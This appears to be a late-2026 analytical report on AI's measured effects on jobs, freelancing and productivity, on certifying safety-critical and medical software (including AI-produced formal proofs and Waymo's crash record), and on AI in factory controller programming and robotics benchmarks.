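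Some press releases probably overstate AI's role in layoffs, but companies in New York have rarely cited it in official notices. In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers reporting large layoffs whether AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. These filings probably understate AI's role, because a company gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract unwelcome attention. They also cover only one state.

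In a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. People lose their jobs in either case, but cuts made in anticipation are evidence of what executives expect, not of what AI can do. Firms may have to reverse them if the technology disappoints.

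Layoffs are low now but could still rise. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, found that companies have tended to delay layoffs from automation until downturns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman expects the same pattern with AI. If so, layoffs will stay low while the economy grows and then jump in a recession, when it will be especially hard to tell how many of them AI caused.

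### Why slower hiring may be the better signal

A firm that needs fewer people can usually wait for some to leave. Laying people off means paying severance, damaging morale and losing knowledge that the firm needs to use AI well, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Hiring therefore reacts sooner than layoffs, and more strongly than total employment. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, ten of whom leave each year, and it normally replaces them all with beginners. If it replaces only five, its junior hiring halves and its engineering staff shrinks by 5%, without any layoffs.

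As of June 2026, Goldman estimated AI's net drag on employment at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries, about twice the monthly average of announced AI layoffs. This gap is consistent with AI reducing employment partly through slower hiring. Goldman finds the effect mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Young technology workers now have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers in general, which is also what slower hiring would be expected to cause.

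Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among people who lose jobs in occupations exposed to AI, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Young people, by contrast, are mostly affected by slower hiring. They never get the job, so they do not appear in any count of layoffs.

Slow hiring doesn't prove that AI is doing the work new hires would have done. Crane and Soto note that a firm expecting AI to replace staff soon may freeze hiring before its productivity rises, to avoid the cost of dismissing people later. Firms also stop hiring when they are worried about demand. The evidence for an AI effect is most convincing when hiring falls in exposed occupations but not in others at the same firm, but the *Canaries* results are least stable in that comparison. Chen and Stratton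 found no significant change in employment at software firms that adopted agents.

### Freelancers

Freelance work can respond faster than hiring, because a client can stop posting jobs. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* describes a business spending study by Ramp, a corporate card provider. The share of spending going to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to AI model providers rose from zero to nearly 3%.

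Firms moved money away from these marketplaces, but AI may not have caused all of the fall. The comparison begins a year before ChatGPT's release, when the pandemic was still boosting remote work. Because AI's share rose almost six times as much as the freelancers' share fell, most of the money for AI must have come from elsewhere.

Small freelance jobs seem to have suffered most. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese-language report. The report also cites counts by Vollna, an outside data firm, showing that postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation.

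AI agents still fail most projects of this size in the Remote Labor Index, but demand can fall because many clients don't need professional quality. A café owner who would once have paid $100 for a poster may be happy with a worse one that costs almost nothing.

Other freelance work has grown. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, examines projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the study's main results, which compare postings in the same month and line of work. Fixed-price projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects. Hourly contracts involving AI had about 41% more hours, but their advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit from the idea that AI creates work, and the comparison doesn't show how many other projects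 disappeared.

Competition may be keeping pay down. Huxiu reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13%. Clients' total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65%. A study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that clients now see highly skilled and less experienced workers as more interchangeable. That would help beginners who use AI well and hurt experts who used to charge more because of their track record.

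Freelance platforms make up a small part of the labour market, and a client who leaves Upwork may hire an employee or use another site. Data from these platforms are useful mainly as an early warning for work that comes in small, well-defined pieces.

### The whole economy

The available series differ in how soon they would register a change, and each could miss some changes altogether:

| Series | When figures appear | A change it could miss |
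|---|---|---|
| Freelance postings | Within days | Clients moving to other platforms |
| Payroll records by age and occupation | Within about two months | Young people giving up their job search |
| Monthly jobs report | Early the next month, then revised | A loss of tens of thousands of jobs |
| Census survey of AI use | Every two weeks | Existing users relying on AI far more |
| Labour productivity | Quarterly, then revised | A small gain, for several years |

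U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The payroll survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so a loss of 6,000 is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Goldman's estimated drag of 11,000 jobs a month is also too small to identify in the national total.

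Unemployment fell because the labour force shrank. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force lost about 178,000 people in November and 1 million over the year. Some may have stopped looking for work because AI had made jobs scarce, but lower immigration is also reducing the number of workers, and many people retire every year. Counting all 1 million as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6%, less than half the low end of Amodei's 10–20% range.

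Wage figures give little support to the view of Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, that the economy has stopped adding jobs because it is running out of people to fill them. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay by more than that.

AI is also creating jobs, at least for now. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, are 319,000 above their normal trend. This figure minus the 208,000 layoffs is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out slower hiring and the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished. A construction boom can also hide weak demand for office workers in the national total. In August, Goldman judged that AI's effects were visible but "limited to a narrow set of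 industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

### How many businesses use AI?

Lichtenberg reports from Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US business establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. If use kept growing at that pace, about half of establishments would use AI by late 2030. However, actual use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

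Like counts of individual users, these figures measure how many firms use AI but not how much they use it. They also mask large differences between industries. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, for example. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover AI use in any business function, so comparing today's figure with older ones would overstate the growth.

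Individuals have adopted AI faster than businesses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But much of that use is outside work, so it adds little to firms' output.

### Is productivity rising?

If AI does more of the country's work, output per hour should eventually rise, but a modest effect would take years to become clear. Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs a month comes to 132,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of US employment. If AI did all of that work with no loss of output, it would add less than 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

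AI also helps people who keep their jobs, and that effect could be larger. If a quarter of the workforce uses AI well enough to save 4% of its hours, and uses the saved time equally productively, output per hour across the economy rises by about 1%. Over four years, that adds a quarter of a percentage point a year, too little for statisticians to distinguish reliably from ordinary fluctuations. The cost of reorganising firms, which causes the productivity J-curve, could hide the gain for longer.

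Direct evidence from workplaces is scarce. Wilkins cites a report by ActivTrak, a company that monitors employees' computer use, which found that people who use AI work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't. This doesn't show that AI lengthens the working day, since the busiest employees may be the most eager to try it. But if AI users do produce more, some of the extra output may come from longer hours rather than higher output per hour.

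A strong productivity figure would also not show by itself that AI was the cause. In late 2026 the economy was growing faster than forecasters had expected, while employment barely rose. Productivity rises whenever output grows and hours worked do not, and the cause could be AI, other new equipment or a shift of workers towards more productive firms.

AI can raise economic growth before it makes anyone more productive. Statisticians count equipment made in the country as output when a company buys it, whether or not the company uses it well. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution. Industry figures should eventually help separate the two, because gains from using AI ought to appear first in computing and publishing, where firms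 use it most, and not only among the companies that make chips and build data centres.

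## Safety-critical control and medical devices

Before a new flight computer or insulin pump can be sold, a regulator or assessor must certify it, which means formally accepting that it is safe enough for its use. Producing the evidence for certification can take much longer than writing the code, and coding is seldom what delays the product's release. Faster coding therefore helps less here than in ordinary software, unless AI also helps produce the safety evidence faster.

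AI can help engineers write conventional control software, which then runs with no AI in it. It can also be the controller itself, as in a driverless car, where trained models interpret sensor data and help decide when to brake. Existing certification can handle conventional software whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it is poorly suited to trained models.

### What certifiers want to see

Before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, the manufacturer and the certification authority agree on which regulations apply, and the manufacturer proposes how to show compliance. Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the safety analysis must consider what happens if each function fails, including when it does something unintended. For example, an autopilot that pushes the nose down at the wrong moment is more dangerous than one that switches itself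 off.

The worst effect of a failure determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels. Rapita Systems, a company that helps manufacturers test such software, lists these requirements for the top three:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
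| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an assessor can pick any line of code and find out why it is there. An independent check is one done by someone other than the developer.

At Level A, testers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the software may deploy the thrust reversers only if the wheels are spinning and the landing gear is carrying weight. Testers need one test where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false.

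A more general industrial standard, IEC 61508, covers equipment such as the systems that shut down a chemical reactor in an emergency. At the strictest of its four levels, a system that runs continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. For software, the standard mostly prescribes development methods for each level. It also requires assessors to be more independent when the hazard is greater.

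ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. It grades a hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent the accident. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its hazards are graded without counting on a driver to react. The standard concentrates on malfunctions, but a trained model can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the car is working as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such failures.

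### Why nobody can test their way to one in a billion

Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours, testers must run it without failure for so long that a system with exactly that failure rate would have only a 1% chance of lasting the whole test. If λ is the failure rate and T is the test time, setting e^(−λT) to 0.01 gives T = 4.6/λ, or about 4.6 billion hours. The table also shows the test times for less demanding targets.

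| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

One failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 6.6 billion hours. Changing the software would, strictly, mean starting again.

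NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this argument in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined the obvious shortcuts, including fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program they analysed, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

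Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and put their outputs to a vote. This works well if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming that they do. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. The same problem could arise with AI if one copy of a model writes the code and another writes the tests, because both may misread a requirement in the same way, and the code will then pass.

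Running a simulation faster than real time helps only when the system handles inputs slowly and someone can quickly tell whether each answer is right. A flight control system doesn't meet the first condition, because it takes at least ten inputs a second. Simulation is still a good way to find faults, but finding none is weak evidence that the system would fail in fewer than one hour in a billion.

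DO-178C assigns no failure probability to software at any level. The figure of one in a billion often listed beside Level A applies to the failure of an aircraft function. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers can calculate failure rates for parts that wear out but have no agreed way to do so for design errors, so aviation relies on a disciplined process for finding and removing them. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can nonetheless quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, and warns that following a standard alone may miss chances to reduce risk there. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

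Trust in the certification process comes from decades of experience with software written by people. AI may make different mistakes, including some that human reviewers have little practice in spotting. Even if AI-written code has fewer bugs on average, certifiers will have to learn whether the existing checks catch the remaining bugs.

### When AI writes conventional control software

A company can let AI write flight software today if engineers then check the result as thoroughly as they would check a colleague's. Aviation rules require a tool to be specially approved, or "qualified", mainly when the company relies on its output without checking it. An AI system that drafts code therefore usually doesn't need to be qualified, but one that replaces a required review does. Qualifying a language model is hard because nobody can fully describe its behaviour in advance.

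AI can still save time on the evidence, because much of it is text. AI can draft requirements, link them to code, write tests and look for gaps. People would then spend their time checking the results, much as software firms have moved work from coding to review.

The law also allows better methods. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, treats DO-178C as an accepted but not compulsory way to comply. An applicant may propose another if it ensures equivalent safety and EASA approves it. The standard is therefore less of an obstacle than it first appears, though someone still has to produce evidence that the alternative is equally safe.

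### Could machine-checked proofs make assurance cheap?

A mathematical proof avoids the testing problem because it covers every possible input. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what the software must do, and a small program checks each step of a proof that the software does it. Few companies could afford this in the past. Verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years.

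In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this. It doesn't matter how often a language model makes mistakes when writing a proof, because the checker rejects invalid attempts and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and would then prefer that code to handwritten code.

Within a year, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, according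 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. They are too long for a person to review, but nobody needs to because the checker does it. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

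Other groups are extending the method. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering a program's complete run on x86, a much more widely used type of processor than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's project. Both projects verified compiled programs, so their results hold even if the compiler has bugs. Aviation companies could use such proofs without new law, because DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets them replace some tests with formal analysis.

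A comparison with seL4 overstates the fall in cost, because the seL4 proof shows that the software does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Autopilot software can run without crashing and still steer the aircraft into a mountain. But Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published specification, so the method can prove more than the absence of crashes.

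### What the proofs leave out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying the right behaviour and modelling the system well. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but engineers had the same difficulty long before AI. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but takes little comfort from hearing that a system is verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

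Proofs also depend on a model of the machine. Anthropic's proofs assumed a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a processor that behaves as described. They did not cover multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or hardware faults. Control software often has to handle several tasks at once and finish each within milliseconds, so a proof that it never crashes leaves out much of what a certifier would want to know.

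The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that software can broadly do what its designers asked and still be dangerous. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct any error. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings led to two crashes that killed 346 people. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either accident, because the errors lay in the requirements, the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's expectations of the crew.

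AI could also help with those, for example by searching for combinations of sensor faults and pilot reactions that the designers overlooked. But no formal checker can verify that such a search is complete. Proofs that are easy to produce will probably shorten certification a good deal for conventional software, but people will still have to decide what the software should do.

### When AI is the controller

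Proof is harder when the program is a trained model. Engineers can state precisely that a valve must close above a certain pressure, but they train a model to recognise pedestrians because they can't define a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. A model's behaviour also depends on millions or billions of numbers, and an assessor can't trace any of them to a requirement.

Small networks with well-defined inputs are an exception. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Its inputs were measurements such as distance and speed, so the researchers could specify what it should do. Models that interpret video are much larger and have no comparable specification.

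Engineers can instead surround the model with conventional software. The model proposes an action, and a simple monitor overrides it if the machine is about to leave a safe range. Engineers can certify the monitor in the usual way. This approach suits machines that become safe when they stop. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

### Driverless cars as the test case

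Driverless cars put AI in control of something that can easily kill people, and they now have a long record. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
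|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it must report these crashes to the federal government, it publishes the data, and its methods have been peer-reviewed. It also adjusts for where its cars drive most. The smallest significant fall, 41–48%, was in rear-end collisions, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

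This evidence was obtainable because human drivers are far less safe than airliners. Human drivers in these areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about four per million hours, or thousands of times the limit for catastrophic failures in aviation. By the formula used earlier, 22 million miles without such a crash would show with 99% confidence that a self-driving car has a lower rate than human drivers. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so they cover that distance in less than six weeks.

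Deaths are rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles in the United States. To rule out a rate of one per 100 million, Waymo would have to drive about 460 million miles without a fatal crash. Other drivers have already caused fatal crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025, so it would need more miles than that. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

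The record also covers only some kinds of driving. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote employee. Waymo also pools miles driven with many versions of its software, so a good average doesn't prove that the latest version is safe.

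Crash rates may not reflect dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Waymo could correct the fault across the whole fleet, which nobody can do with human drivers. But a bad update could spread just as widely, so Waymo reviews each new version before release using a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable.

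Driverless cars are good evidence that society will let AI control machines without a proof that its code is correct, at least where humans have a poor safety record and companies can gain experience in small steps. They are weaker evidence that this change can be sudden. Waymo's four million miles a week are about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the United States. If its mileage doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to reach 1%.

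### How medical devices reach patients

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, sorts programs by the harm they could cause. Class A software cannot injure anyone, Class B could cause a minor injury, and Class C could cause serious injury or death. Developers of Class C software must document its detailed design and test its individual parts, while Class A needs much less. Nobody can put a reliable probability on software failure, so developers must assume for this classification that the software will fail.

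In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market:

- **510(k) clearance** requires evidence that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and has a target of 150 days.
- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials. The target is 180 days, or 320 if outside experts advise.

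These targets leave out the time companies spend answering questions, but they suggest that gathering evidence takes longer than the review. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most had come through the 510(k) route.

The FDA can also approve updates to a device's AI in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the updates, how it will test them and what harm they might do. Suppose a program flags possible strokes on scans from three brands of scanner, and its maker wants to add a fourth. If the approved plan covers this change and the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. The company could not use the plan to turn a tool that alerts radiologists into one that replaces them, because that would change the device's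 purpose.

Companies can, however, apply to sell AI that works alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. Years before modern chatbots, regulators had therefore accepted automated diagnosis for one narrow question with a measurable answer.

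### What happened to radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Both periods have passed, and radiologists are in great demand. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

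Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and much of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. If AI did all the reading, each radiologist could do about 56% more work (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). Hospitals could respond by employing fewer radiologists, but cheaper and faster scans also encourage doctors to order more.

Recent evidence on AI-assisted mammogram reading is impressive. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

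Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% fewer readings.

That is a large saving of expert labour, and it came with better care. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether AI could screen women without one. If a 44% saving applied to all the reading in Mousa's figures, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time. Growing demand for scans could take up that time within a few years.

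Hinton's mistake shows the risk of inferring job losses from success at one task. It is weaker evidence about AI that can also write to patients, discuss a case with a surgeon and plan further scans, because the image-reading programs of the past ten years could do none of these.

### How the rules changed in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Some programs can now recommend a single course of action without device review, provided that only one option is medically appropriate and the doctor can check the reasoning behind it. Companies can therefore bring some of these programs to market faster, but the exemption depends on a doctor remaining in charge.

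The European Commission has proposed delaying the main duties of the EU's AI Act for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. In aviation, EASA consulted until February 2026 on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI. The proposals focus on systems that assist people or work alongside them, so even these draft rules would not cover an airliner flown by a trained model alone.

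Regulators are adapting road rules to fully automated driving. In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved a draft global regulation that would require makers of automated driving systems to present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in use. Since July, California's police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

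## Manufacturing and other physical work

Factory work includes programming the controllers that run machines, planning production and maintenance, and handling and assembling things by hand. AI can already do part of the programming and planning, but manual work is much harder to automate. AI-controlled robots have improved quickly since September 2026, but the best success rate on a varied set of real tasks for two-armed robots is still about 41%.

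### Programming the machines

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that runs equipment such as conveyors, presses and grippers. Many times a second, it completes a scan, in which it reads the sensors, runs its program and switches motors and valves on or off. Engineers often write the program in Structured Text, a language defined in an international standard.

These programs are hard to test because the result depends on how the machine responds. Suppose a gripper must grip a part before a lift raises it. The program signals the gripper to close, waits half a second and starts the lift. If the gripper is slower than usual, the lift rises without the part. The commands came in the right order, so a test that checked only the commands would pass. On a real line the same fault could damage equipment or stop production, so engineers can't test the program by just running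 it there.

Controller manufacturers sell their own programming tools, and code for one brand often needs changes before it runs on another. Factories rarely publish their programs, so models have fewer examples to learn from. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025) describes one response, a system that looks up vendor-specific material and runs on the company's premises.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, tested AI-written programs in simulated plants. They wrote 100 tasks based on real industrial projects and ran each program under several conditions, such as slower equipment. The table shows how often two of the models completed the task:

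| Difficulty | What the program must coordinate | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One basic function | 84% | 97% |
| Medium | Several functions of one job | 84% | 83% |
| Hard | Separate jobs that share equipment | 25% | 14% |

GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of runs on the hard tasks that involved moving machinery into position. Each model wrote three separate programs for every task, with no tools and no way to test or revise its work. The test also left out the GPT-6 models, so current agents would probably do better.

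Kim and colleagues tried four published methods for generating and verifying code, but none consistently improved the results. One program could never finish its task because it waited for confirmation that a part had arrived before letting go of it, and the part could not arrive until it let go. The program still passed every check that the AI had written for it, because the checks contained the same misunderstanding.

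Some faults last only a moment. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written programs with correct ones after every scan. Across 301 tasks and eight models, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 failures the researchers examined closely, because the program had gone wrong for a few scans and then recovered. A wrong signal that lasts a hundredth of a second may be harmless, but it could also start a press. Having the AI write several versions, repair them and choose one with its own tests raised the success rate from 75% to 83%.

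A good simulator makes controller programming much more like ordinary coding, because a program can check the result and an agent can keep trying. AI is likely to improve quickly at this work in plants that have accurate simulators. Many older plants don't have one, and building one requires measuring the real machines. Even the simulator that Kim and colleagues built leaves out contact forces, and nobody has checked it against physical equipment.

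### Planning and maintenance

Deciding the order of production runs or how much stock to hold is largely office work, and AI should affect it in much the same way as other office work. Maintenance combines office work with physical work. If a sensor picks up unusual vibration in a motor, a model may be able to predict that a bearing will fail, order a new one and book a technician, but the technician still has to reach the motor and replace the bearing.

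Predicting breakdowns also requires examples of them, and a well-run factory has few of any one kind. For the next few years, AI is therefore more likely to reduce unplanned stoppages than to replace most maintenance staff.

### Why manual work is hard to automate

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models can solve mathematics problems at the level of an international gold medallist but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Picking up a pencil feels easy because people have practised handling objects all their lives and adjust their grip without thinking.

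Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but robots have little comparable experience to learn from because nobody had kept a similar record of the movements and forces involved in ordinary work. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google trained a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations in 2023. Collecting them had taken 13 robots 17 months. The largest version of the resulting model could give only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

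Production lines also require very high reliability, because a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a robot needs 20 steps to assemble a product and succeeds at each one 99% of the time, it completes the product about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Failures per 1,000 products |
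|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 878 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 2 |

These figures assume independent failures. A robot would do better if it had time to notice a dropped screw and pick up another, but a car plant may finish a car every minute or so, and a delay at one station can soon hold up the line.

### How good are AI-controlled robots?

Until recently, researchers expected language models to plan a robot's work while specialised models controlled its movements. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can specify exactly where a gripper should go, and it was briefly the top-rated model on a leading robot benchmark.

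In the first independent tests, Astra controlled a robot arm. It put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but solved a precision puzzle in only two of 20, according to *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026). *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) found that on a two-armed robot, Astra chose and handled the right object in 90% of attempts at a harder selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each attempt cost about $5.

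XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has a broader test in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026, in Chinese). The newer model could tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

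Progress is uneven across tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid and five practice attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts and fitted a part onto a conveyor cart every time. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

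Specialised robot models still have an advantage in some kinds of movement. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four leading language models followed instructions and understood space better than specialised models. All four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. Every language model did worse when camera images were poor. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

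In late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, which includes making milk tea and working as a cashier, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). A system can score 41% on single tasks and still score zero on complete jobs, because a complete job takes many steps and a robot that is 90% reliable at each step rarely finishes 20 of them.

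Speed and cost are further obstacles. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that the top language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark that uses real robots. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing.

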